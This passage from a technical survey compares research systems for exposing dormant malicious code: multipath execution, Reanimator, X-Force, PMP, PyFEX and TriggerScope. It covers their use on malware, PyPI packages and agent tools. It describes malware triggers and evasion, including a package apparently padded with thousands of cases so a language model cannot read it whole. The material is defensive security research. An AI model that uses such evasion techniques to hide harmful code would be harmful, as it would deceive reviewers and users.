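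Extra blocks are not always interesting. Many samples check for a mutex, a marker that programs can use to stop a second copy from running. When the system runs such a program as if the marker were there, the program may exit. In the samples that gained less than 10%, most of the new code handled errors.

The main purpose of other samples appeared only on a second path. The Kriz virus first looks for a particular file in the Windows system folder. If the file is missing, the virus copies itself there and stops, so an ordinary run shows only the installation. In the Blaster worm, the system found an attack on a website and the dates that trigger it. The printed code requires a day after the 15th and a month from August onward.

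### Too many paths for the time available

Saving or restoring a snapshot took about 4 milliseconds on a 2007 desktop computer, and snapshots averaged 3.5 MB. Running the paths took much longer. Many worms search for new victims in an endless loop, so the system stopped each path after 20 seconds. It also stopped the analysis of each sample after 100 seconds, which is enough time for only five paths that don't end on their own.

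At that point, 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths. Moser and colleagues expected a longer time limit to increase coverage. It probably would for some samples, but paths multiply so fast that doubling the time may allow the system to explore only one more independent check.

The system saves some work on text comparisons, for which MineSweeper needed a handwritten summary. It recognizes when a program is comparing text character by character and tries only two cases, one where the first characters differ and one where the whole text matches.

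Moser and colleagues also proposed merging paths whose snapshots are similar, but they did not build this. *PyFEX* (2026) describes a tool for Python programs that merges paths where they rejoin.

### Effects that a snapshot cannot undo

The Vienna snapshots contain a program's memory but not the disk. If a program deletes a file on one path, the file will still be missing on the next. Moser and colleagues report few problems with programs that write to files, but they were studying malware. When testing a clean-up tool, the first path might empty a folder and leave nothing to delete on the second.

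Rewinding causes more trouble when a program communicates with a remote server. If the system rewinds the program to a point before it sent a message, the program will send the message again. The server will then receive it twice and usually end the connection.

The researchers therefore cut the program off from the network and simulated the replies. Every attempt to connect or send data appears to succeed, and every attempt to read returns random characters. Because these characters carry labels, the solver can later replace them with the text the program checks for. This suits programs such as rxBot, which waits for commands on a chat network, because the system can find a command and observe its effects without contacting the real server.

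Random characters are a poor substitute for a reply when the program needs the reply's content. The fake exchange servers from 2026 downloaded their malware after launch, and a solver cannot reconstruct that malware from the code that downloads it. *An Orchestrated Sandbox for Side-Channel Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems Malware* (2025) describes a newer malware sandbox that can replay a remote server's responses on demand, but only if someone has the right responses.

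Developers now build snapshots into sandboxes for AI agents, mainly so that an agent can try several approaches and drop the ones that fail. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that saves files and running programs together in about 11 milliseconds and restores them in about 2. Restoring files this way would solve the empty-folder problem if the sandbox manages that folder. However, DeltaBox does not undo changes on remote systems. ADK, Google's kit for building agents, leaves restoring outside systems to the developer, according to its documentation page *Rewind sessions for agents*.

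One solution is to hold back outside effects until someone decides to keep them. Wang and Zheng (2026) propose this for agents in *Fork, Explore, Commit* but leave it to future work. The approach would suit testing an email tool, because the tester could read the held message and then discard it. It would work less well for a tool that needs a reply before it can continue.

Another solution is to reverse each effect afterwards. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for databases that an agent changes through an MCP server. Before each change, it saves the rows that the change will affect. To rewind, it starts with the latest change and works backwards, restoring the old rows and deleting any new ones. In a test on 50 database tasks, managing the database and the sandbox in this way added 3% to the total time.

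Planarian rejects any call it can't reverse, and the prototype can reverse only database commands. It also assumes that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime. These rules are reasonable for protecting a user from an agent's mistakes, but they seriously limit a tester, because sending email and spending money are among the effects that most need testing and are hard or impossible to reverse.

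### Reanimator: finding dormant code by its resemblance to other code

*Identifying Dormant Functionality in Malware Programs*, a 2010 paper by Milani Comparetti, Salvaneschi and colleagues, describes a method that doesn't need to run the dormant code. Their system, Reanimator, searches a program for code that resembles code already observed running in another program. This works because malware authors often reuse code.

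Reanimator first runs a sample in a sandbox and uses nine handwritten rules to recognize behavior such as sending spam or recording keystrokes. It then traces the data involved to find the code responsible, leaving out general-purpose routines that many programs share. It fingerprints this code by recording how groups of ten basic blocks connect and what kinds of instruction they contain, then searches other programs for the same fingerprints.

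To check Reanimator's accuracy, the researchers took fingerprints of six behaviors from one bot (a program that takes orders from a remote operator) and searched 207 other bots for them. They had the source code of all these bots, so they could compare the results with those of MOSS, a source-code plagiarism detector. In five cases, Reanimator correctly found a match where MOSS reported little similarity. In 27 cases, MOSS reported high similarity but Reanimator found nothing. In 13 of these, the compiled program did not contain the code, and the other 14 were real misses. A search of 1,949 ordinary Windows files produced no false matches.

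The researchers then searched 14,761 probable bots collected from real attacks. The table compares the results with those from a single sandbox run of each program.

| Behavior | Programs found by the sandbox | Programs found by Reanimator | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a back door | 2,854 | 1,061 | 543 |
| Sending spam | 207 | 613 | 0 |
| Capturing network traffic | 163 | 474 | 0 |
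| Shutting down another program | 4 | 462 | 0 |
| Recording keystrokes | 0 | 413 | 0 |
| Flooding a target with traffic | 0 | 513 | 0 |

Reanimator found almost three times as many programs that can capture network traffic as the sandbox did, but it missed all 163 that the sandbox caught. Milani Comparetti and colleagues explain that each set of fingerprints covers only one way of writing a function, so different code for the same purpose needs its own set. The two methods therefore work best together, and Reanimator adds only about a quarter of a second per program.

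A match shows that a program contains certain code, but not what triggers the code or whether any input can reach it. The fingerprints also depend on how the source code was compiled. When the researchers rebuilt ten bots with another company's compiler, five of the six sets of fingerprints no longer matched any of the bots.

Small changes are another weak point. The line added to postmark-mcp only put one more field into an email request, so it probably didn't create even one new basic block, let alone ten.

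A behavior also has to run in the sandbox at least once before Reanimator can search for it, so a logic bomb that has never gone off there stays hidden, however many programs contain it. Milani Comparetti and colleagues suggest using multipath execution to trigger the behavior in one sample, after which Reanimator could look for the same code in all the others.

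## X-Force and PMP: forcing branches without a valid input

MineSweeper and the Vienna system both look for an input that leads down a new branch, and they skip the branch if they can't find one. X-Force, which Peng, Deng and colleagues described in 2014, takes the branch anyway. It runs a Windows program on random input, overrides the outcomes of a few branches and repairs the crashes that follow. The analyst doesn't need to know what input the program expects. X-Force doesn't have to solve the branch conditions, so a check that uses a secure hash function doesn't stop it.

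The program modelled on MyDoom attacks only at 10:06 on 9 November. X-Force would reach the attack on its fifth run, by forcing one more of the program's four time checks on each run after the first. It would show only which checks it had forced, so the analyst would have to read them to learn when the attack happens. MineSweeper's solver would supply the date and time.

### Repairing an empty pointer

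Forcing a branch often skips the preparation that later code relies on. The paper's example is a program with hidden code that redirects traffic for a website. It reads a number and runs two checks on it. If the number passes the first, the program reserves memory for a record. If it passes the second, the program generates a domain name, writes it into the record and stores the record in a table. Later, the program looks up the record and redirects traffic for that domain.

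On an ordinary run with a random number, both checks might fail and nothing happens. X-Force then runs the program again and forces only the second check. The program now tries to fill in a record that has no memory. It has a pointer to the record, which is a value that should hold a memory address, but the pointer is still 0. Using it would normally crash the program. X-Force prevents this in four steps (the address 5000 is only for illustration):

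1. X-Force checks every memory access, and it notices that the program is about to use address 4, which is the empty pointer plus an offset of 4.
2. It reserves a new block of memory at address 5000.
3. It changes the pointer from 0 to 5000. The program has already made a copy of the pointer and calculated 0 + 4 from it, so X-Force also changes the copy to 5000 and the calculated address to 5004.
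4. The program uses the new block and carries on.

Without the third step, the program would write the domain name into the new block, but its original pointer would still be empty, so it could not find the name again. X-Force therefore has to record which values the program derives from one another by copying, adding or subtracting. The Vienna system keeps similar records so that it can change an input consistently.

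The program also needs a dictionary file to generate the domain name. If the file is missing, X-Force supplies random values, and the program redirects a random domain. Peng and colleagues argue that the name doesn't matter as long as the run exposes the redirection.

Ending a run at the first crash proved impractical for X-Force because crashes were very common without real input. Skipping the faulty instruction didn't work either, because it corrupted the program's data and led to more errors. X-Force still skips a few kinds of instruction, such as a division by zero. It also limits loops whose length depends on the input, since a random number could keep them running forever.

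### Choosing which branches to force

X-Force first runs the program without forcing any branches. It then looks for branches where the program has gone only one way, and for each one schedules a new run that forces the other way. If a new run reaches further branches, X-Force can force one of those as well. Peng and colleagues call this a linear search because the number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the program.

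This search works well for nested checks like those in the MyDoom example, because each forced check reveals the next, but it works poorly for combinations of independent checks. Suppose all ten checks in the clean-up tool come out as no on the first run. Ten more runs, each with one result changed to yes, would cover both branches of every check. But none of the eleven runs would have yes, no and yes for checks 3, 5 and 7, the combination that destroys live files without a backup.

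X-Force can also run an exponential search, which would try all 1,024 combinations, but this is practical only for small parts of a program. A third option, the quadratic search, goes deeper only where a run reveals something new about indirect calls, in which the program chooses the function at run time.

To reduce the number of runs, X-Force forces only branches that depend on the program's input. This skips many checks inside utility routines, because the input doesn't affect their outcome. But, like the Vienna system, X-Force would probably also skip a check on a simple count of tool calls, such as the one in Deadbugz.

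In tests on 12 ordinary programs, X-Force forced an average of 1.4 to 12.9 branches per run, depending on the program. The highest average was for the compiler gcc, which made nearly 30,000 branch decisions per run. Forcing more branches would multiply the combinations to try and increase the risk of contradicting something the program had already established.

### What X-Force found

The 12 programs came from SPEC 2000, a standard benchmark collection. In 11 of them, X-Force reached every instruction that the benchmark's own inputs reached, plus others. In gcc it reached 227,546 instructions, compared with 157,451 for the benchmark's inputs, but this took 26,606 runs and about 48 hours. The exception was a Perl interpreter, where X-Force reached only 33,643 instructions, compared with 55,964 for the benchmark's inputs. What the interpreter does depends on the structure of a whole script,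 which forcing a few branches does not reproduce well.

Peng and colleagues also ran S2E, a symbolic execution system, on six of the programs. It reached between 1% and 34% of their basic blocks. In three of the programs it got stuck in the loops that read the input.

The researchers counted the library functions (ready-made routines for tasks such as deleting a file or opening a connection) that each of ten malware samples called. X-Force found 1.7 to 6 times as many as an ordinary run. IDA Pro, which reads a program without running it, found about as many as X-Force in the six samples whose code was not packed or disguised, but it couldn't show values that the programs calculate as they run, such as the name of the file to delete.

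One sample, dg003.exe, receives commands from a remote server. Other analysts had already published a report on the sample, and the server was no longer active when Peng and colleagues ran their own test. In about five hours and 800 runs, X-Force found six actions that the report didn't mention, including restarting the computer and deleting every file on the disk. Peng and colleagues suspect that the server had sent only some of its possible commands during the earlier analysis.

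The record of the disk-wiping code's forced run shows the program listing folders one by one and trying to delete the files in them by name. X-Force skipped the delete operation itself, so the analysts saw what the program would have deleted without losing the files.

### PMP: preparing the memory in advance

X-Force's main practical problem is speed. Peng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 473 times compared with PIN, the monitoring software on which X-Force is built. *PMP*, a 2020 paper by You, Zhang and colleagues, cites this figure as the slowdown compared with running a program normally. Since PIN itself slows programs down, the slowdown compared with a normal run was probably even larger.

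PMP forces branches in much the same way, but it prepares for bad pointers before the program starts. It reserves a region of memory (4 MB in the tests) beginning at address 0 and divides it into eight-byte slots. Each slot holds the address of a randomly chosen slot in the same region. PMP also fills the program's uninitialized variables with such addresses.

An empty pointer now leads to real memory. In one of the paper's examples, the program follows an empty pointer to address 8 and finds the number 14,416 there. It then uses that number as an address, which is also inside the region. However many such steps the program takes, it will almost always land on another valid slot.

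Filling the region with zeros would also prevent these crashes, but every bad pointer would then lead to address 0. A program might store a password through one pointer, then try to read a file name through another and get the password instead. Random addresses make this unlikely. A 4 MB region has 524,288 slots, so two unrelated pointers have a one in 524,288 chance of starting with the same address. Two blocks of 4,096 bytes each have about a one in 500 chance of overlapping.

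These are the odds for a single pair, but 1,000 randomly filled pointers form about half a million pairs, which makes the chance of at least one collision about 61%. PMP therefore runs each path twice with different random values and keeps only the results that appear in both runs. This doesn't help when the program itself sets two pointers to 0 and a forced branch skips the code that would have given them proper addresses, because both pointers then lead to the same place in every run.

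X-Force has to check every memory access in case it needs a repair, and follow every copy, addition and subtraction so that it can repair related pointers together. PMP does neither, because it prepares memory so that a bad pointer already leads somewhere usable. It still has to fill new variables when the program calls a function or requests memory, but preparing memory took only 13% of its running time, while running the program's own code took 84%.

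### How the two systems compare

You and colleagues tested both systems on the 12 SPEC programs and on 400 malware samples for Linux, collected between 2016 and 2018.

| Measure | X-Force | PMP |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per second (SPEC) | 0.15 | 12.6 |
| Instructions covered (SPEC) | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| Runs that failed (SPEC) | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Reported dependences with mismatched types (SPEC) | 19.6% | 2.6% |
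| Reported dependences also seen in normal runs (SPEC) | 50.6% | 60.6% |
| Distinct system-call sequences per sample (malware) | 67.4 | 133.4 |

PMP was 84 times faster than X-Force on the SPEC programs but reached hardly any more code. For gcc, the search took 58 minutes instead of four days, and both systems covered only about half of the instructions. The PMP paper attributes this low coverage to the linear search. Suppose a program uses the same routine to check two arguments and exits if either is empty. The search forces the first check to pass and marks that branch outcome as covered. It then doesn't force that outcome again when the routine checks the second argument, so the program exits before doing anything interesting.

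The two rows on dependences measure how well each system tracks data. A dependence exists when one instruction writes a value to memory and another later reads it. An analyst could use dependences to find out, for example, whether the contents of a password file end up in an outgoing message. Nobody has a complete list of the true dependences in these programs, so the PMP paper used two partial checks.

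The first check finds dependences that must be false because the two instructions handle different types of data, such as a whole number and a pointer. These made up 19.6% of X-Force's reports and 2.6% of PMP's. The second finds dependences that must be true because they also occurred when the programs ran on the benchmark's normal inputs. Neither check can determine whether the remaining 37% of PMP's reports are true or false.

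In each of the 12 programs, PMP found more of the dependences known to be true than X-Force did. These raw counts are better evidence about missed dependences than the ten-point gap in the second check, which the paper interprets as 10% fewer missed dependences. Both percentages are shares of what each system reported, not of all the true dependences, so they don't measure how many either system missed.

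A smaller test separates errors in the data from errors in the choice of path. Wei You and colleagues made both systems follow exactly the paths that one program, mcf, takes on its normal inputs. On the smallest input, PMP found all 1,847 true dependences and reported no false ones. X-Force missed 17 and reported 28 false ones. It doesn't follow pointers inside library code, so it loses track of them when a library function copies a block of memory. Using a memory region filled with zeros led to 4 misses and 5 false reports.

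The researchers gave each system five minutes per malware sample. They reported that PMP exposed 98% more distinct sequences of system calls, which are requests to the operating system, than X-Force. In the abstract, they call these sequences malicious behaviors, but a sequence can be harmless or come from a path that no real input would take. PMP was only 9.8 times faster than X-Force on these samples. Cuckoo, a widely used sandbox that runs each sample once, recorded an average of 41.7 sequences.

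Botacin wrote a separate forced-execution tool and ran it on the 21,000 Windows samples that had caused trouble for concolic execution. It worked on all of them and raised coverage by more than 10% in about 82%. However, all the methods in the study together found a new indicator of compromise, such as another server address, in only 3% of samples. Analysts could therefore learn little about the malware's purpose from much of the extra code.

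### When a forced effect could really happen

The main objection to forced execution is that it can send a program down an infeasible path. Suppose a tool works on a scratch folder in test mode and on the live folder otherwise. At the end, it checks the mode again and empties the folder it worked on only if it is in test mode. If an analyst runs the tool in normal mode and forces only the second check, the tool empties the live folder. No real input could make it do that, because both checks give the same result unless one is forced.

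The data on a forced path can also be meaningless. Gatt, Vella and Micallef (2014), in *Challenges faced when Forcing Malware Execution down Hidden Paths*, give the example of a program that tries to open a missing file. They argue that forcing the program to continue reveals nothing, because the rest of that code can't work without the file. They still chose forced execution for their own work because it is faster than concolic execution. *PyFEX*, which applies forced execution to Python, also treats incoherent data on infeasible paths as a major challenge.

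Gatt and colleagues go too far in claiming that such a path reveals nothing. X-Force exposed the disk-wiping code in dg003.exe without a working server, and an attempt to delete files is informative even if it fails. Their point is stronger when the missing data determines the effect. One sample tested by You and colleagues runs commands from a remote server, but only after a long exchange to confirm its identity. PMP got past the exchange by forcing 28 branches. This showed that the program can run commands, but not which commands the server would send.

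Peng and colleagues accept that X-Force explores infeasible paths and defend it on three grounds. First, many uses, such as listing the functions a program can call, don't depend on the exact path. Second, X-Force forces very few branches, and most of those it forced in the linear search check whether the program received its parameters, opened its files or found the right settings. Third, it forces only branches that the input affects.

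The second argument is good when the forced check depends on something outside the program that could easily be different. Another sample, Win32/PWSteal.F, steals passwords saved in Internet Explorer and Firefox. It showed no malicious behavior in an ordinary sandbox because there were no saved passwords to steal. X-Force forced the checks for saved passwords, which many real computers would pass.

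The number of forced branches is less reassuring, because forcing just one produced an impossible result in the test-mode example. The third argument doesn't help there either, because the mode is an input. Peng and colleagues suspected that many forced paths are feasible and planned to check this with a symbolic execution tool, but neither the X-Force paper nor the PMP paper reports how many are feasible.

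Forced execution is therefore better at showing that a tool contains code for an action than at showing when the action would happen. If a forced run deletes files, that alone doesn't show that the tool is malicious or that it would ever delete those particular files. An analyst could then use a solver-based search like MineSweeper's to look for an input that passes the forced checks. If the search finds one, the analyst can run the tool on that input without forcing any branches and see whether it still deletes the files.

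## PyFEX: forced execution for Python code

X-Force and PMP work on machine code, but many agent tools are written in Python, where a forced branch causes different problems. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) examined the code of 110,482 MCP servers in seven programming languages. Python accounted for 43% of the servers and 42% of the tools, and TypeScript for 33% of the servers and 42% of the tools.

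In 2026, Meng Wang and colleagues described PyFEX, which brings forced execution to Python. An interpreter normally translates a Python program into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and then runs them one by one. The researchers built PyFEX into the standard interpreter, so it also works on programs that come only as bytecode, as some Python malware does.

### Errors, missing modules and unknown types

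Python programs rarely handle memory addresses directly, so they seldom need the pointer repairs that X-Force makes. When an operation fails, the interpreter raises an exception, an error signal that stops the program unless the code catches it. Common causes are a module (a file of reusable code) that isn't installed, an attribute (a named part of an object) that doesn't exist, and a server that doesn't respond.

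A program can fail in many ways, but every exception arises at one of a limited set of bytecode instructions. For example, the instruction that calls a function fails if the function is missing, the arguments are wrong or the object being called isn't a function. PyFEX can handle all three cases there.

Choosing a replacement for the missing result is harder, because Python code usually doesn't declare whether a variable will hold a number, a piece of text or a list. If a download fails, the program might search the reply for a word, loop over it or read its third item. PyFEX therefore supplies a synthetic object, a stand-in that accepts any operation and returns another synthetic object. If a module is missing, PyFEX creates a synthetic module containing synthetic functions.

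To measure how much Python code depends on its surroundings, *AgentExecutor* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,000 functions from five open-source projects, each on its own. On average, only 4% of the lines executed. Language-model agents then installed missing packages and wrote the missing imports and values, and the best single attempt for each function executed 90% of the lines on average. PyFEX starts with an easier problem because it usually has the rest of the package. *LExecutor* (2023) instead uses a neural network to predict likely values for the missing ones, but this doesn't guarantee that the run reflects real behavior.

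Python programs can also assemble text while running and then execute it as code. Malware authors often use this to hide what a program does, and 77% of the malicious packages in the researchers' main test did it. The new code runs in the same interpreter, so PyFEX can force its branches too. *FV8* (Pantelaios and Kapravelos, 2024) describes a forced-execution system for JavaScript. According to *PyFEX*, FV8 forces only conditional blocks that contain certain functions, such as those that run generated code. This saves time but can miss harmful code that doesn't use those functions.

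### How PyFEX explores a package

1. PyFEX starts with the files that normally run when someone installs or starts the package.
2. At each branch, it makes a copy of the running process. The original goes the way the condition says, and the copy goes the other way. PyFEX also forces programs out of loops early and injects errors to reach the code that handles them.
3. When an operation fails, PyFEX suppresses the exception, supplies a synthetic object and lets the process continue.
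4. The two processes run separately until they reach the first point that every path from the branch must pass. The process that arrives first continues. When a slower one arrives, it hands over its data and stops.
5. A loop can repeat at most 200 times by default. After that, PyFEX forces the program to move on.
6. PyFEX then lists every function that the package has defined but not yet run. It calls each one in a separate process, with synthetic objects as arguments where needed.

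Unlike X-Force, PyFEX doesn't restart the program for each new choice of branches. The last step also reaches functions that a package offers to other programs but never calls itself. In one malicious package, ultrarequest, the hidden code was in a part of the library that represents web errors, so installing the package wouldn't necessarily run it. (OSCAR, another system for testing packages, calls such functions with generated arguments.)

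Synthetic objects also record where they came from and what the program did with them. The paper's VBucks example is a program that steals login tokens for the chat service Discord. A sandbox has no token to find, so PyFEX supplies a synthetic one, which the program uses to request the victim's account details. The request fails, so PyFEX supplies synthetic details as well, and the program sends these to the attacker's server. An analyst can then see from the log that data derived from a Discord token file would have left the machine.

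### How separate the paths are

Each process has its own memory, but PyFEX lets processes exchange values. For example, ransomware might look for shared network drives in a loop and then encrypt the files on them. If one process runs the loop and another skips it, the second can copy the drive name it needs from the first. PyFEX prefers real values to synthetic ones, and if several processes have different real values, it prefers the one from the path the program would have taken without forcing.

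After a merge, the surviving process uses its own values first. If one of them is synthetic and the other branch has a real value, it uses the real value instead. If a value causes an error, PyFEX tries the alternatives and creates a new synthetic object only when none of them works. These rules keep the program running, but they can combine data from branches that no real run would take together.

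Merging can also hide combinations that are possible. For the clean-up tool with its ten independent checks, merging reduces the number of processes PyFEX needs from 1,024 to two at a time, because the two branches of each check rejoin before the next. But the code after the last check then runs only once, with one set of values, so the run shows the tool destroying live files without a backup only if the surviving process happens to have the values that cause this.

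The paper doesn't mention a separate copy of the disk for each process. If the processes share a disk, a file that one path deletes could be missing on another, as in the Vienna system.

### A calculator with thousands of checks

One malicious package in the paper poses as a fast calculator. Its calculation function looks up the two numbers and the operation in thousands of stored cases and returns the stored answer, without doing any arithmetic. But if the first number is 100, the function runs disguised code that reads settings from the computer's environment, where programs often keep passwords, and sends data over the internet. The researchers think the attacker added so many cases to make the code too long for a language model to read at once.

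Someone who only installed the package would not see this, because installation doesn't call the calculation function. PyFEX detects that the function hasn't run and calls it with synthetic numbers. It then forces both outcomes of every check, including the check for 100, and logs the attempt to read the settings and send data. PyFEX doesn't need to identify 100 as the trigger, although an analyst could find it by looking up the forced check in the code.

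Most stored cases make three comparisons, and a mismatch in any of them leads to the next case. Without merging, there would be three paths to the second case, nine to the third and 59,049 to the eleventh. The package appears to be ressy, the most extreme example in the researchers' collection, with 10,405 "if" statements in one function. PyFEX never needed more than three processes at a time for it.

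To measure the effect of merging more generally, the researchers simulated forced execution without it. This required an average of 955 processes per package, compared with 44 for PyFEX. The 955 average excludes 73 packages that would each have needed more than 100,000 processes.

### Detecting malicious packages

PyFEX logs function calls but doesn't assess whether they are harmful. For the tests, the researchers built PyFEXScan, which uses the language model GPT-4.1-mini to assess from the log whether the package is malicious. The model doesn't influence the run.

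The researchers began with 10,920 packages that existing collections listed as malicious, all from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. They removed 112 that turned out to be harmless, including 53 that only printed a message, and then removed near-duplicates. This left 2,961 malicious packages, and they added the same number of popular harmless ones.

The PyFEX paper compares PyFEXScan with four tools that examine packages without running them (Malguard, EA4MP, GuardDog and Bandit4Mal) and with Package Analysis, which also runs them in a sandbox. GPT-5 gave a verdict based on the results from Package Analysis.

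| Detector | Alarms that were correct | Malicious packages caught |
|---|---|---|
| PyFEXScan | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Malguard | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| EA4MP | 91.3% | 86.0% |
| GuardDog | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Bandit4Mal | 83.8% | 71.8% |
| Package Analysis with GPT-5 | 93.6% | 83.8% |
| Package Analysis with GPT-5, sandbox results only | 50.0% | 45.2% |

PyFEXScan's percentages correspond to about 3 missed packages and 27 false alarms. The last row is the most relevant comparison for judging forced execution, because that method also uses a language model to read the record of a run. Half of its alarms were wrong, which is no better than guessing when half of the packages are malicious. The researchers explain that 59% of the malicious packages either checked their surroundings before acting or hid code in functions that an ordinary run doesn't call.

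The comparison probably favors PyFEXScan somewhat. The researchers found the 112 mislabeled packages by inspecting cases where PyFEXScan's results differed from the original labels. The collections' maintainers confirmed the corrections, but any wrong labels that matched PyFEXScan's results would have stayed in the test.

A second test used 417 malicious programs that their authors had packed into standalone files, each containing about 319 bytecode files. The other tools couldn't analyze these files. *PyFEX* gives no separate detection rate for these programs but sorts them by type. The largest group, 244 programs, mainly ran other malware. Eight of the 417 were broken or empty.

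### Forcing branches compared with surviving errors

The researchers switched individual features on and off to see how much code each one added.

| Feature | Extra statements run | Extra function calls | Packages measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling dormant functions | 47% more in total | Not given | The malicious collection |
| Forcing branches | 20 per package | 17 per package | Those using evasion techniques |
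| Surviving errors | 93 per package | 71 per package | Those that ran into errors |

Continuing after errors added more than four times as many statements per package as forcing branches did, but the two averages come from different groups of packages. The two features also complement each other, since a forced branch often leads straight to an error. Many of the errors occurred because the attackers' servers no longer existed. Only 29 of the servers the malware tried to contact still responded.

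Calling dormant functions was the most important way to reach new code. In 564 of the 2,961 malicious packages, harmful code ran only when another program called a particular function. A tester who installed and imported these packages without calling any functions would have missed the harmful code.

The paper also reports overall gains of 5.0% in statements and 8.9% in function calls. It doesn't explain how these figures relate to the 47%, though they may cover only forcing and error recovery. It also doesn't report what share of each package remained unexecuted or how many of the forced paths a real input could take.

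### Ninety days of new packages

The researchers ran PyFEXScan on new PyPI uploads for 90 days from 1 August 2025. It flagged 222 of 50,427 packages, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 212 were malicious and previously unknown. Those 212 packages had already received 91,648 downloads. The other ten were false alarms, far fewer than the false-alarm rate in the first test would have predicted for that many packages.

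Eight of the ten involved harmless programs that did drastic things, such as administration scripts that stop other programs. The language model explained these programs correctly in writing but still gave the verdict "malicious". The other two involved security-testing tools. PyFEX had called every function in them, including attacks that users were supposed to read as examples.

Nobody checked all the packages that PyFEXScan didn't flag in the live test, so the number of malicious packages it missed is unknown. The researchers found that it had passed some packages that PyPI later removed, including tools that try large numbers of Instagram or Amazon account names to see which exist. PyFEX had logged this activity, but the language model didn't classify it as malicious.

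Eleven of the packages PyFEXScan detected belonged to one campaign. As advertised, they downloaded and ran a program from an address the user supplied, but they also secretly downloaded and ran a second program from an address hidden in the code. A legitimate tool might make the same two function calls. PyFEX could distinguish the cases because its log recorded whether the address came from the user or from the package.

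On average, PyFEX took 75 seconds per package on a desktop workstation with 128 GB of memory. At that speed, one machine would need about 44 days to process the 50,427 packages one at a time, so it could keep up with new uploads. Large libraries take longer because PyFEX tries to call all their functions. The researchers suggest starting with the functions that lead to the most other code.

### What PyFEX cannot reach

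PyFEX can't reveal encrypted code if the key is missing, for example because the server that hosted it has shut down. A synthetic object can stand in for the key, but it can't decrypt anything. The log may still show that the program tried to download a key and run the decrypted result, which is suspicious in itself.

Python packages often include parts written in C or C++ for speed. PyFEX records the calls to these parts and the data passed to them but can't force branches inside them. The PyFEX paper suggests using a system like X-Force for that code.

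The PyFEX paper reports tests on PyPI packages and standalone Python programs, but none on MCP servers, agent skills or other agent tools. Its detection rates and running times therefore apply only to the kinds of software tested.

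## TriggerScope: telling logic bombs from ordinary conditions

Most of PyFEXScan's false alarms in live use involved harmless programs that did something drastic. Even a perfect record of what hidden code does would not solve this problem, because the same effect can be harmless in one program and an attack in another. For example, the clean-up tool's delete option guards a destructive effect just as a logic bomb does, but it is harmless because the caller asks for the deletion.

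In *TriggerScope*, Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues (2016) proposed detecting logic bombs mainly by examining the conditions that trigger them. Their system searches Android apps for conditions that hold only in narrow circumstances. One of their examples is a navigation app for soldiers that, after 22 December 2016, asks its server for a long route instead of the shortest one. The date check is unusual, but using the phone's location and the network is normal for a navigation app, so even a tool that forced the hidden code to run would record only an ordinary request for a route.

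### How TriggerScope reads a condition

TriggerScope follows an app's bytecode symbolically, without running the app. The bytecode alone does not show what a check means. The navigation app's source code checks whether the current date is after 22 December 2016, but in the bytecode this becomes a comparison of some number with zero. TriggerScope therefore models the Android functions that handle times, locations and text messages, and labels the values that come from them. The labels show that the number is the result of the date check.

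Next, TriggerScope works out path conditions, as MineSweeper does. If several paths lead to the same block of code, it joins their conditions with "or". In the navigation app, let p be the date check and q the condition for reaching that check. The code that displays the route runs after the two branches have rejoined, so its condition is

(p ∧ q) ∨ (¬p ∧ q)

where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". One of p and ¬p is always true, so TriggerScope simplifies this to q. Without this step, it would treat everything after the date check as depending on the date.

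TriggerScope then classifies a condition as suspicious if it compares the current time with a fixed value, tests whether the phone is in a certain area, or looks for fixed text in a message or its sender's number. It doesn't count recurring time checks, such as those a game uses to do something every few seconds.

Finally, TriggerScope searches the code behind each suspicious check for sensitive operations, which include file operations and every function that requires an Android permission. It also follows indirect effects, such as when the guarded code changes a setting that a later check tests. A last filter removes obviously harmless checks, such as comparing a stored time with zero to see whether the app has set it yet.

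The list of sensitive operations is deliberately broad, since it has to include an ordinary request for a route. TriggerScope therefore relies mostly on its test for narrow conditions to separate logic bombs from normal code. That test would cause trouble for agent tools. TriggerScope doesn't examine tool arguments, but extending its rule for messages to them would flag the clean-up tool, which compares the caller's text with the fixed word "delete" before deleting files.

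### What TriggerScope found

The researchers collected 9,582 apps from Google's app store that use time, location or message functions, and treated them all as harmless. TriggerScope finished analyzing 9,313 of them within its limit of one hour per app, taking 219 seconds on average. Of these, 1,386 contained a check on time, location or messages. The later steps reduced this to 35 apps, a false-alarm rate of 0.38% of all the apps analyzed.

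TriggerScope also detected all 14 malicious apps in the test. An outside team wrote 11 of them for a US defense research program, to resemble malware from state attackers. The other three were real malware, including Holy Colbert, which sent spam to all of the user's contacts on 21 May 2011. Fourteen apps are too few to establish a detection rate, since a method that catches 90% of such apps would have a 23% chance of catching all 14.

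Fratantonio and colleagues inspected the 35 flagged apps by hand and found that most of the triggers had ordinary purposes:

- Several apps checked whether a trial version had expired.
- One app welcomed users who arrived at Yamagata Station in Japan.
- A banking app checked whether a message came from the bank's own number.
- Another app checked that the latitude was between −90 and 90, which is true everywhere on Earth.

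Two of the apps contained what the researchers describe as backdoors. RemoteLock lets users lock and unlock their phones by text message with a keyword of their choice, but a long fixed string in its code also unlocks any phone running the app. MyRemotePhone sends the phone's location to anyone who texts it the right words. The researchers still counted both apps as false alarms, so the 0.38% slightly understates how useful the alarms were.

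The test gives less evidence about what TriggerScope missed, because the researchers checked only 20 of the apps in which it found no suspicious condition, for about ten minutes each. TriggerScope also can't fully analyze code that an app loads while running, and it has no access to code on a remote server like Deadbugz. Samhi (2026) points out that Android starts some functions that the app's own code never calls directly, which makes analysis harder for methods that don't run the program. TriggerScope handles many of these cases by modeling how Android works.

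### A rebuilt version with far more false alarms

Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, tried to replicate these results. They couldn't get TriggerScope, so they wrote their own version, TSOpen, from the published description. They used existing Java software for much of the work, whereas the original team wrote TriggerScope mostly in C++. The original researchers read the replication paper and saw no significant problem with TSOpen's design.

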